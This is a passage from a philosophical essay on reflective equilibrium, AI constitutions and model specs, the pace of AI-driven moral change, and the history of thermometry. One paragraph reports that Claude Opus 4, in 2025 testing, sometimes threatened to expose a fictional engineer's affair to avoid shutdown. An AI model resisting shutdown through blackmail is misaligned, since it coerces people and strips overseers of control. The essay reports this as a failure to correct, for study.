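*Botender* (2025) describes a tool that leaves more of the decision to people. It helps an online community design a shared bot whose rules are written as prompts. The tool generates cases meant to show where members disagree or the bot needs improving, and members discuss them and revise the rules. The designers draw on reflective equilibrium, and note that the most useful cases often conflict with a current principle or divide the group. Members can see one another's reactions, so they rely less on the tool to identify what went wrong. But the tool still chooses the cases, so a community won't revise its rule on animals if it never sees a case about hens.

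Researchers have apparently not yet measured which commitment people revise after a chatbot shows them a moral inconsistency. They could recruit people who hold all three claims and have the chatbot show everyone the same contradiction. It would make no suggestion to one group and would suggest that each of three other groups drop a different claim. If the groups mostly dropped the same claim, the fear of the chatbot's influence would be exaggerated. If each group dropped whichever claim the chatbot suggested, the user's freedom to choose would have very little effect on which claim gave way.

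### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

The same choice arises when an AI system's conduct conflicts with its developer's principles. Brophy thinks that developers should handle it by treating alignment as a process of wide reflective equilibrium, and matches each part of that method to parts of an AI system's development. The raw text that a model first learns from corresponds to people's unfiltered moral reactions. Human ratings and hand-picked example answers correspond to considered judgments. The written constitution and the regularities in the model's behaviour correspond to principles. The background theories include ethics, law and psychology, as well as the constitution and the instructions that developers give a model before each conversation.

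Brophy's mapping has a problem because it places the constitution among both the principles and the background theories. Background theories are used to test principles, and under Daniels's independence constraint they need some support of their own. A constitution in both roles would be tested against itself. The mapping works better if the constitution stays among the principles and the background theories come from sources like psychology and law, which developers don't write.

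Brophy complains that developers revise models to fit constitutions but not the reverse. To address this, he proposes scoring how well a model's judgments, its principles and various ethical theories cohere. A persistently bad score would trigger a human-supervised review of the constitution. Such a score could flag the woman's triad, but it would be equally bad whichever of the three claims was at fault, so the people overseeing the review would still need a ranking.

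Sometimes only one side of an inconsistency should be revised. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy describes this as a disequilibrium between the model's principles and its judgments under stress. Revising the principles to permit blackmail would be absurd. His complaint is stronger when a model follows a principle faithfully and informed people think the result is wrong.

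Brophy admits that the analogy is imperfect. In his view, language models have no consciousness or real understanding, so their "judgments" are outputs, and their explanations may be rationalisations. Developers often care more about safe behaviour, and sometimes good publicity, than about justified moral beliefs. A constitution is also an instruction from its developer and lacks the independent support that a scientific theory has. He concludes that the designers do the real reflecting.

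This concession matters more than Brophy allows. He hopes that training which resembles reflective equilibrium will gain some of the method's credibility. But if only the designers reflect, it gains the credibility of their equilibrium, which users may have had no part in reaching. Brophy sees this risk too, and recommends feedback from many groups and experiments with several constitutions.

### How developers revise their constitutions

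Constitutions are less fixed than Brophy's complaint suggests. Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution with a new one in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls the text a "living document" and sought comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, as well as from earlier versions of Claude. The title page of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

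So the principles change from one edition to the next, but while an edition is in force, other commitments are supposed to give way to it. On its web page for the current text, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls it "the final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. In belief-revision terms, the constitution is the most entrenched item. That is sensible for a company that wants its staff to train toward one standard, but somebody then has to decide when to reopen the standard.

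Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the constitution gives reasons for its guidance. This should make revision easier, because a critic who knows the reason for a rule can show that the rule fails to serve it in some case, rather than only say that they dislike the rule.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This change in circumstances is a good reason to revise a text, but it is different from finding that a principle gives the wrong answer in a particular case.

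OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly ranks instructions by who gave them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits set by both. This "chain of command" doesn't by itself rank honesty against care when both apply and nobody has given an instruction.

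Worked examples could show which commitment should give way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions of the spec philosophically and practically similar. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in hard cases. If honesty, care and human agency all favour the same answer, the example doesn't show which of them would give way in a conflict.

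A new edition of a developer's principles doesn't prove that judgments about cases can correct principles as well as be corrected by them, because the developer could have rewritten the principles for other reasons. Developers could show that this happens by publishing a log that gives, for each change, the case that prompted it, why they changed the principle instead of retraining the model, and who decided.

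### Four candidates for the decision

Most philosophers who defend reflective equilibrium would leave the decision to the individual. Scanlon calls the search for it "essentially a first-person enterprise", and DePaul thinks each inquirer should revise whatever they are less committed to. But the woman's ranking of her commitments may be a product of the conversation. She could make every choice herself and still reach the conclusion that the chatbot's choice of opening case made likely. To reduce this risk, the tool could ask how firmly she holds each of the conflicting beliefs, mixed in with many others, before it reveals the conflict. It could then list all three repairs in random order. This wouldn't remove her own bias, since she has a brother to think of and hens have no say in her decision.

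The **developer** has seen far more conflicts than any user, can apply one policy consistently, and can be held publicly responsible if that policy is bad. But it would be judging its own product, with revenue at stake, and its ranking of commitments would reach everyone who uses that product. If the developer ranked cheap food above preventing animal suffering, and its users came to agree, fewer of them would point out a mistake in that ranking.

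An **AI system** can end up deciding even if nobody appoints it. Landes and colleagues found that language models' advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded people as much as human advice did, although people rated the human advisers as more trustworthy. An AI system has no relatives whose livelihood depends on the decision, and it might well notice more of the consequences of each way of resolving the inconsistency. But its ranking of the commitments comes from the training that people are trying to assess. When Anthropic asks a Claude model for input on the constitution, the model's approval is weak evidence, because Anthropic trained it to fit an earlier version or something similar. An objection would be stronger evidence, just as criticism from a flattering chatbot is more informative than its praise.

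The remaining candidate is a **public process**. In 2021 the ethicists Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed one called "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". They started from the Moral Machine, a survey in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. They want public attitudes to enter a deliberation that looks for coherence between those attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles, rather than have policymakers simply adopt the majority's preferences. Attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree and for less where ethicists largely agree, and policymakers may set some aside altogether. The difficulty is that whoever decides which disagreements are reasonable and which attitudes to set aside holds much of the power the process was meant to share.

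In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, Baderin (2017) gives the public a narrower job. People outside philosophy would judge particular cases, while a philosopher would supply the principles and work out how to resolve conflicts between the principles and the judgments. Baderin divides the work this way because a judgment can't support a principle if the person derived it from that principle. Philosophers know which theory each case favours and may have built their careers on one of those theories. Scientists face a similar problem when they classify their own observations, so they often give the job to assistants who don't know what result the scientists expect.

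Baderin doubts that the public could do more than this, since many people have no settled principles on the topics philosophers debate. Their answers also depend on whether the question is general or about a particular case. In one study, people said in general that no one deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but accepted such rewards when they read about particular talented people. Where the public disagrees about a case, Baderin would start from the majority's judgment and give it less weight the more divided people are.

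AI threatens the independence that makes public judgments useful here. Baderin notes that someone who has absorbed a principle can apply it without realising. If a developer trains a chatbot on a constitution, and millions of people pick up their reactions to cases from that chatbot, their judgments will partly reflect the constitution. Even people who had never read the constitution would then be poor judges of it, for the same reason that philosophers are poor judges of their own theories.

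Consultation can also change very little. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed people about disadvantage and described the result as a partnership between philosophers and the public. Baderin points out that they added one item to their list of basic capabilities, the ability to communicate in the local language, but mostly reinterpreted what people told them to fit their existing categories. Baderin suggests that a philosopher who consistently refuses to adjust a theory to public judgments isn't serious about the method. Outsiders could apply the same test to an AI developer by checking how often the developer revised its constitution when the public's judgment went against it.

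## Can values be rebuilt piece by piece at the pace AI sets?

No matter who decides which commitment to replace, people have to judge the new one by the commitments they keep. This is manageable when commitments change one at a time, but if many change at once, people may have too few settled commitments left to judge the new ones by.

Neurath's sailors avoid this problem because they replace each beam as soon as they remove it and rely on the rest of the ship while they work. In the passage that *Otto Neurath, 1882–1945* quotes, they can reshape the ship "entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction".

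### Neurath's conditions applied to values

Suppose a society stops believing that adult children must look after frail parents. Children who held that belief fed their parents and took them to the doctor. If the society doesn't arrange for someone else to do this at once, frail parents will go without care, however good the arguments against the old duty were.

Medicine went through a gap of this kind when mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, a case described in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023). This raised the question of whether doctors could keep someone on a ventilator to preserve organs for donation. Most ethicists eventually agreed that they could, preferably with prior consent, and medicine adopted the concept of brain death. Until then, doctors had no settled view of what they owed these patients. The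 philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors argue that such moral uncertainty is a large part of what makes new technologies disruptive.

The condition about support requires people to judge a new value by beliefs they aren't changing at the same time. For example, they might judge the new arrangement for fathers by their beliefs that neglect is bad and that people should keep promises. If chatbots have also been changing people's beliefs about neglect and promises, those beliefs are poor support.

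Because the work must be gradual, only part of the ship can be rebuilt at once, but a society could eventually replace every value it has and still follow Neurath's rules. The rules therefore give old values no special protection. They also don't guarantee a good result, since small steps can add up to a large drift.

### Counting the untested changes

Testing a new commitment takes time. People have to hear the objections, apply the commitment to awkward cases and see how it works out for those who live by it. If a society makes *r* changes a year and each takes *d* years to test, then after the first *d* years

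number of untested changes = *r* × *d*

Queueing theorists use the same relation, called Little's law, to work out how many customers are in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay.

Suppose a society has 100 commitments and a testing delay of ten years. Judging a new commitment usually requires several others, so assume it requires five. Assume also that people can't tell which of their commitments are sound, so they in effect pick the five at random.

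| Changes a year | Untested commitments | Tested commitments | Chance that all five supports are tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 34% |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 8% |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

If the pace rises from two changes a year to eight, the number of untested commitments quadruples, but the chance that all of a new value's support has been tested falls from about one in three to about one in 4,600. People would then almost always be judging new values partly by other new values.

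The table assumes that no commitment changes twice within ten years. If changes happen at random, some commitments will change more than once, and eight changes a year will leave about 55 commitments untested instead of 80. Untested commitments may also be good.

The delay matters as much as the rate, and it varies a lot. A woman who takes a job abroad on a chatbot's advice may learn within months that her father can't cope, but may not learn for forty years whether she is content for her own children to treat her the same way. With a forty-year delay, even two changes a year would leave 80 untested.

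AI could shorten part of the delay by finding objections and awkward cases in minutes, but the woman would still take just as long to grow old. A reliable science of society would help more, because people could predict the effects of a change before making it. Neurath hoped to make the social sciences as predictive as physics or astronomy, but *Otto Neurath, 1882–1945* notes that this failed.

### How fast are values changing?

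American opinion on same-sex marriage is one of the fastest well-documented moral changes. In Gallup's surveys, support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. When support first passed 50% in 2011, same-sex couples had been marrying in the Netherlands for ten years and in Massachusetts for seven, so Americans could look at actual marriages before most of them changed their minds. Related commitments also stayed in place, and about nine in ten Americans still told Gallup that adultery is wrong. Even at this speed, changing one commitment took a generation.

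AI use has grown much faster. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the figure for all the company's products at 1.2 billion in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with at least five numbered versions in between, an average of one every two and a half months or less.

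No one has measured how fast AI is changing people's values, and these figures don't show it. The number of users shows how many people chatbots could influence, and a new model may give the same moral advice as the old one. The persuasion experiments measure the effects of one or a few conversations, and nobody knows how those add up over years. Kanwal and Tran list measuring AI's long-run influence on preferences as work still to be done. So we can't say whether AI is adding eight changes a year, two, or hardly any.

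Researchers could get a first estimate of how fast values change by asking the same people the same 100 moral questions every year and counting the answers that change and stay changed. Comparing heavy users of AI with light users would hint at whether AI caused the changes, though the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

Rapid adoption is a concern even if few values change. While Americans disagreed about marriage, each side could hear the other's case from people who believed it. If a billion people pick up the same new view from a few models within three years, hardly anyone may be left to defend the old one.

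### What earlier technologies did to morality

In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra (2013) starts from a version of the circularity problem in which people need norms to judge new technologies, but those technologies can destabilise the norms. He thinks people can accept this influence without becoming slaves to technology, as long as their morality is both robust and flexible.

On his account, morality mostly consists of routines that people follow without noticing. When a technology upsets a routine, "cold" morality becomes "hot" ethics, in which people argue about what to do. They may then settle into a new routine. For example, hosts once offered guests cigarettes as a courtesy, but X-rays and computer-aided statistics helped show that smoking is harmful, and the same offer would now shock people.

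Swierstra's main example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Fear of pregnancy and disgrace had helped enforce the rule against sex outside marriage, and the pill removed much of that fear. Over the following decades, the Dutch came to accept sex before marriage and to treat women's sexual autonomy as a principle, and they made marital rape a crime. He concludes that morality usually changes in groups of related norms rather than one norm at a time.

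This makes it difficult to replace values piece by piece, because changing some values changes others too. The Dutch case did take decades, and people argued about it in public throughout. But linked changes use up more of a society's capacity for testing values than is apparent. If each change brings three others with it, and each of those needs its own test, a society that makes two changes a year has eight to test.

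A technology can change morality without giving anyone moral advice. Danaher and Sætra list six ways: it can change people's options, make decisions easier or harder, enable new relationships, alter what people expect of one another, shift the balance of power, and change how people perceive a situation. An AI companion that chats with a frail father all day could do most of these. His daughter gains an option, moving away becomes easier for her, and he may come to expect fewer visits. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to them, adds that concepts affect how a technology changes morality. In this example, much would depend on whether the family counts the chats as "company".

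Danaher and Sætra say little about how quickly these mechanisms work, but their discussion of second-order effects is relevant to the testing delay. They cite the economist Marina Adshade's argument that contraception weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage, that some people who had sex outside marriage as a result had children anyway, and that the stigma on unmarried parents then weakened as well. Someone who assessed contraception only by its first effects would have missed the change in attitudes to unmarried parents.

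Values have changed at very different speeds. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (2022), Hopster, Arora and colleagues suggest that pistols contributed to the end of duelling in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century. Aristocrats had switched from swords to pistols, which men with no training in swordsmanship could also use. Once tradesmen duelled with pistols too, the practice no longer set aristocrats apart.

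The plough had a much longer influence. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with childcare, so in plough societies men did most of the farming. Cultures that traditionally used ploughs still have less equal gender norms, even after researchers allow for income, religion and many other factors. The effect is small but robust. Slow change, then, isn't necessarily well tested. People had centuries to correct these norms, and traces of them have outlasted the farming that produced them.

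In *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, Hopster (2021) describes disruptions as more likely than other social changes to be rapid and unanticipated, and as leaving open what will replace the old order. This description fits the pill better than a chatbot that slightly favors some views. Religious authorities denounced the pill, so people knew that sexual morality was in question. A chatbot that shifts its users' views through ordinary advice could leave morality "cold" in Swierstra's sense. People won't start testing a changed value if they don't notice the change, so the delay in the calculation would have no end.

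### Proposals to control the pace

Kanwal and Tran would limit how far an AI system may move a person's preferences. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system with those under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The distance between the two at time *t* is the gap, and they propose two rules:

gap at time *t* ≤ δ, for every *t*

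sum of the gaps over all times ≤ *B*

They mean the first rule to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap. If δ is 5 points on a 100-point scale, a system could move someone 5 points in the first week and keep them there. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one week to the next. Also, several systems could each stay within the limit but together move a person much further.

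Kanwal and Tran leave δ, *B* and the baseline open. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where people's existing preferences encode harm, as with discrimination or addiction. In such cases a large change caused by AI might be an improvement, and a limit on influence would hold it back.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, wants an AI system that might rewrite itself many times to keep its own goals stable or change them at a modest pace. In one version, the distance between the system's goals at the start and end of each interval may not exceed a number *k*. In another, the system aims for a target amount of change, so if its goals had changed too little, it would have to change them more. Goertzel doesn't propose a figure for the limit or the target, and offers sketches of arguments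 instead of full proofs.

The most ambitious version also lets the system revise how it measures distance, as long as each revision is gradual by its current measure. Goertzel thinks this can be a "virtuous rather than vicious sort of circle". His argument that the process would settle down uses a second, fixed measure that only the analyst uses. Like the system, people whose values are drifting judge each change without a fixed measure, so they may call a change small because earlier changes have altered what they count as large.

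So neither proposal specifies how fast human values can safely change. The calculation of untested changes suggests a way to set a limit. If a society wants no more than *U* untested commitments, it can make at most *U*/*d* changes a year. If *U* is 20, that means two changes a year when testing takes ten years, and one every two years when testing takes forty. The limit should therefore be much stricter for values about bringing up children than for values people can test in a few months.

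No developer controls how many values a society changes. But a developer could avoid changing how its chatbot leans on many moral topics in the same release, and could keep the previous version available so that people can compare the two.

### Conversions and reforms that shouldn't wait

DePaul would object to a rule that values must change gradually, because he wants reflective equilibrium to allow sudden moral conversions. In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), he argues that experiences such as reading novels can improve a person's capacity for moral judgment. If so, someone who has just had such an experience may be right to trust their new judgments over their old ones, even if many have changed at once.

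Conversions are often less sweeping than they look. Suppose a man who was brought up to despise a neighbouring people lives among them for a month and drops a dozen judgments about whom to hire, trust and marry. All twelve rested on the belief that these people are dishonest, and the month gave him good evidence against it. The twelve changes follow from correcting that one belief, so he doesn't need to test each one separately. He relied on his eyesight, his memory and his views about honesty throughout.

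He also has neighbours who haven't converted and will argue with him. One person's conversion barely changes a society, and others can watch how it turns out. If a chatbot converted a hundred million people in a year, each conversion might seem just as reasonable to the convert, but far fewer people would be left to question it.

Moral reforms have also come too slowly. Pennsylvania's Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery (1780) freed nobody who was already enslaved. It applied to children born afterwards to enslaved mothers, and even they had to serve until the age of 28. The state didn't end slavery completely until 1847. Neurath's image seems to recommend this kind of piecemeal reform, and enslaved people suffered because it was so slow.

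A society can quickly adopt a commitment that follows from ones it has long held. Pennsylvanians didn't need 67 years to find out whether slavery was wrong, because they already believed that cruelty is wrong and that nobody should sell a child away from its mother. Those beliefs were as well tested as any they had.

Hopster and colleagues describe a similar route to fast change. People may already think a practice is wrong, or at least not ideal, but find the alternative too expensive. If a technology makes the alternative cheap, they can start acting on their values quite quickly. Some developers of meat substitutes hope for this. A sudden fall in factory farming would then not be a sign that anyone had tampered with people's values.

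Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) argue in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* that disruption is a burden in itself, but that a disruptive technology may still contribute to significant moral progress. They add that people may have unequal access to the resources for coping with disruption. For example, only a wealthy daughter can pay for carers while her society rethinks what children owe their parents.

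### Justification or safety?

Safety is a strong reason for piecemeal change. If people change a few things at a time, a mistake does less damage and is easier to reverse. This holds even when they are right about the values. A society might be fully justified in deciding that daughters don't owe their fathers daily care, and still be reckless to act on it before anyone has built care homes. Delay also harms people, as it did in Pennsylvania, so the case for piecemeal change is weakest where the present arrangement is doing serious harm.

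Justifying a change in values requires people to keep enough sound commitments fixed while they revise others, but it doesn't require the change itself to be slow. The opponents of slavery had such commitments. They could say which beliefs supported their conclusion, and could see that those beliefs hadn't come from the abolitionists' pamphlets.

Someone who suspects that AI has influenced their values often can't pick out the unaffected ones to rely on, because experiments on moral advice suggest that people are poor at telling which of their judgments an AI system has shifted. They are much more like the people in the table, who draw their supports at random and need most of their commitments to be sound. For them, keeping the number of simultaneous changes small is necessary for justification as well as for safety. They could make more changes at once wherever a written record or an experiment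 showed which commitments AI hadn't affected.

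## Does the history of the thermometer show how a circular standard can improve?

Changing a few values at a time leaves people with tested commitments to rely on, but it doesn't explain how a faulty set of values could produce a better one. Coherentists can point to the thermometer as a faulty standard that did lead to better ones. In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker used his own scale. By the end of the nineteenth century, physicists were correcting thermometers by hundredths of a degree. Throughout that time, people could check a thermometer only against bodily sensation, other thermometers, and theories tested with thermometers.

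### The problem of nomic measurement

The user of a mercury thermometer needs a rule to turn the height of the mercury column into a temperature. The usual rule is that equal rises in the column mean equal rises in temperature. To test the rule, someone could plot the height against the true temperature and see whether the points form a straight line, but they would need a thermometer they already trusted to find the true temperature.

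In a 2004 book on the history of the thermometer, the philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "involving a law"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the general form. Someone wants to measure a quantity X but can observe only another quantity, Y. They need a law, X = *f*(Y), but they can't test it by observation because that would require knowing X as well as Y.

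The problem had practical consequences, because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Each row of the table shows the readings of three thermometers in the same conditions. Their makers had set all three to read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

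Anyone who trusts mercury will conclude that water expands unevenly, and anyone who trusts water will conclude the same about mercury.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing equal amounts of boiling and ice-cold water. He assumed that the mixture's temperature would be exactly halfway between the two, so a good thermometer should read 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. But his calculation depended on warming water by one degree always taking the same amount of heat. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it was cooler. To find out who was right, they would have needed a thermometer to measure how much heat water absorbs at each temperature.

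### From sensation to numbers

People first judged temperature by touch, assuming that their feelings of warmth and cold reflected something in the objects they touched. Later they made thermoscopes, glass tubes of liquid with no numbered scale, which can show only that one thing is warmer than another. They took these devices seriously because the liquid mostly rose when things felt warmer, and without that agreement they would have had no reason to connect its movement with heat.

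People had trusted the thermoscope because it generally agreed with their sensations of hot and cold, but they then used it to correct those sensations. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in a bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the whole bucket. Chang calls the relation between the two standards the principle of respect. According to NYU's notes, a later standard must show "sufficient agreement" with the earlier one, but may contradict it in places.

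To put numbers on the tube, makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Their proposals included the melting point of butter, the greatest heat of summer and the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars. A thermoscope could rule out bad candidates, since its liquid should return to the same mark each time the event happens. Many makers settled on the boiling point of water, which they wrongly assumed was fixed. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then didn't boil until 112°C.

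The Royal Society's committee on thermometers, set up in 1776, found a partial remedy. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, because the steam stayed close to 100°C even when the water was hotter. A century later, John Aitken discovered that steam can cool below that temperature without condensing if the air contains no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is dusty. Chang regards this as luck, and the method might have failed on a planet with clean air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* attributes fixity to "disciplined handling of a materially messy world".

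### Regnault's test

Fixed points didn't settle which liquid to trust at temperatures between or beyond them. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without relying on any theory of heat by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with one another, a property he called comparability.

Mercury failed because its readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air did much better, since two thermometers that Regnault filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C up to about 340°C. He chose air for all temperatures above 100°C. He couldn't have chosen just any gas, because a thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas (sulphur dioxide) drifted almost 3°C away from the air thermometer by 320°C.

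The test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove it. The test assumes little else, so its results are hard to dispute. But it might not have produced a useful result, because every type of thermometer could have failed, or several types could have passed with readings that differed from one type to another. Passing also doesn't prove that a thermometer is right, because all air thermometers could stretch the scale in the same places.

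Regnault's apparatus even contained mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited. They measured the temperature of a little air in the connecting tubes, where their errors were too small to affect the result. He could keep using a faulty standard once he knew which measurements its errors would distort.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but objected in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) that the air thermometer still gave only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on the properties of one substance. He wanted a definition that would hold for any substance, and based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal engine that does work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. On Thomson's scale, a unit of heat does the same amount of work in falling through any one degree.

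Thomson assumed that the engine doesn't use up any heat, as a waterwheel doesn't use up water. He mentioned in a footnote that James Joule disagreed. Joule was right, and in 1854 Thomson replaced his definition. On the new scale, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Agreement with existing thermometers also counted in favour of Thomson's second scale. It differed from the air thermometer by less than half a degree between 0°C and 300°C, whereas an air thermometer reading of 200°C was about 180 degrees on his first scale.

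Nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists had to approach the scale by correcting gas thermometers. NYU's notes describe a method from 1887 named after Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier. It starts from the equation

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is the pressure of a gas, v its volume, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. The term φ measures how far the gas departs from an ideal gas, and calculating φ requires T, the quantity the physicist is trying to find. The physicist therefore pretends that the uncorrected thermometer already gives T, calculates φ, uses φ to correct the thermometer, and repeats the calculation with the corrected reading.

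This method is circular, but it works because the corrections shrink quickly. For air at the melting point of ice, φ is about 0.0012, so the first correction is about 0.12%. Because φ depends on the cube of the temperature, a 0.12% error in the temperature changes φ by about 0.35%, which changes the corrected temperature by only about 0.0004%. The method would have failed if the corrections had grown, or if different gases had led to different final temperatures. Chang points out that physicists had to check both, and that Joule and Thomson were wrong to stop after one small correction.

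### Progress without proof

Chang calls this kind of inquiry epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, investigate the world with it, and use what they learn to correct it. He borrowed the idea from mathematics, where a person can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly applying the same rule to get 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142. Anyone can check the answer by squaring it. People measuring temperature had no such check, and no single rule took them from one stage to the next. Chang says in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that how people find the next step needs much more study.

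Chang distinguishes two ways iteration can help. In enrichment, people keep the old standard and add to it, as when they put numbers on a thermoscope. In self-correction, they use the standard to find its own faults. His example is a pair of scratched glasses, through which he can see well enough to notice the scratches.

Chang calls his position "progressive coherentism". According to NYU's notes, he thinks coherentism shows its potential only as "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification". He defines progress as improvement in qualities people generally value in knowledge, such as precision, consistency and scope, rather than as getting closer to the truth, since nobody could tell whether that had happened.

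This answers only part of the critic's argument. It shows that people can improve a standard they can't prove, so the lack of an independent foundation is no reason to give up on judging AI. But the critic wants a reason to think a chatbot's advice is acceptable, and advice can become more consistent, more precise and wider in scope while remaining bad. Chang accepts that iteration can reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as an example. The people involved may not recognise a dead end for a long time.

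### Is there something there to converge on?

In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts that measurement develops through loops but argues that it can still reveal facts independent of human interests. He relies on two features of successful measurement, convergence and precision.

Measurements converge when methods that rest on different assumptions give the same result. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the electric charge on drops of oil, and treated the same jittering only as a source of error. They got similar numbers. Their agreement doesn't test whether matter consists of particles, because both assumed that it does, but neither assumed the number in advance.

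Precision matters because numbers are harder to reinterpret than categories. A biologist can change the definition of a rodent if guinea pigs don't fit it, but a physicist who gets 100 from one vessel and 101 from another can't change the difference between those numbers. Repeated readings will converge only if the world is stable enough at that point. Isaac concludes that readings that do converge represent "fixed points" that exist whatever theory people hold about them.

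Chang doesn't go this far. He thinks we can't reach truth in the sense of correspondence to reality, but that convergence gives people a stable basis for further inquiry. Isaac claims less than he may seem to, since he commits himself only to the pattern of distances between fixed points, not to any account of what temperature is.

I find Isaac's argument convincing for the particle number, where the methods were so different. Precision alone is weaker evidence, as the steam point shows. It was stable for generations because of dust that nobody had noticed, so it was a fact about the world, but only about steam in dusty air. Moral agreement could likewise be stable because of an unnoticed condition, such as everyone having consulted the same few chatbots.

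### Measuring well-being

Well-being falls between heat and morality. People can report how satisfied they are, but we have no instrument to check their reports, and what counts as a good life is partly a question about values.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a popular five-item questionnaire. Its designers showed in 1985 that a single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation in people's answers. They also compared it with other evidence. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, for example, scores correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active and self-directed they were.

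*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron 2016) points out that this procedure follows the same coherentist logic as Chang's history. Researchers begin with a rough idea of well-being, design questions, and check that the answers fit with each other and with everything else they know. Alexandrova and Haybron think this is sound in theory but too weak in practice, because almost everything correlates with well-being. Two questionnaires could both pass even if one suggested that money matters more than relationships and the other suggested the reverse.

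Something like this has happened in research on well-being. People's evaluations of their lives track material prosperity more closely, while their reported feelings are more closely related to whether they have friends to count on and others treat them with respect. Statistics can't show which questionnaire is better, so researchers also have to ask what well-being is. Alexandrova adds in The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?* that the evidence used to test these questionnaires often comes from other, similar questionnaires. This is like testing a mercury thermometer against others made of the same glass.

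A poor starting point can also last. Thompson (2023), in *Path-Dependence in Measurement*, argues that questionnaires about racial discrimination focus on how individuals treat one another and neglect institutions, and that these questionnaires prevent better ones from developing. Refining a measure doesn't help if its first version left out something important, so Thompson wants researchers to evaluate that first version. If a developer first defines good advice as advice that users like, and requires every later measure to agree with that definition, the result may be a very precise measure of what users like rather than of whether the advice is good.

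Respondents can change too. According to *Statistics is not measurement*, clinical researchers often find that changes in patients' health don't fully explain changes in how they rate it. This is known as response shift. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who rates their back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After experiencing renal colic, which is far more painful, the person rates the same back pain 3. People may also change how much importance they give to different parts of life, or what they think the question means.

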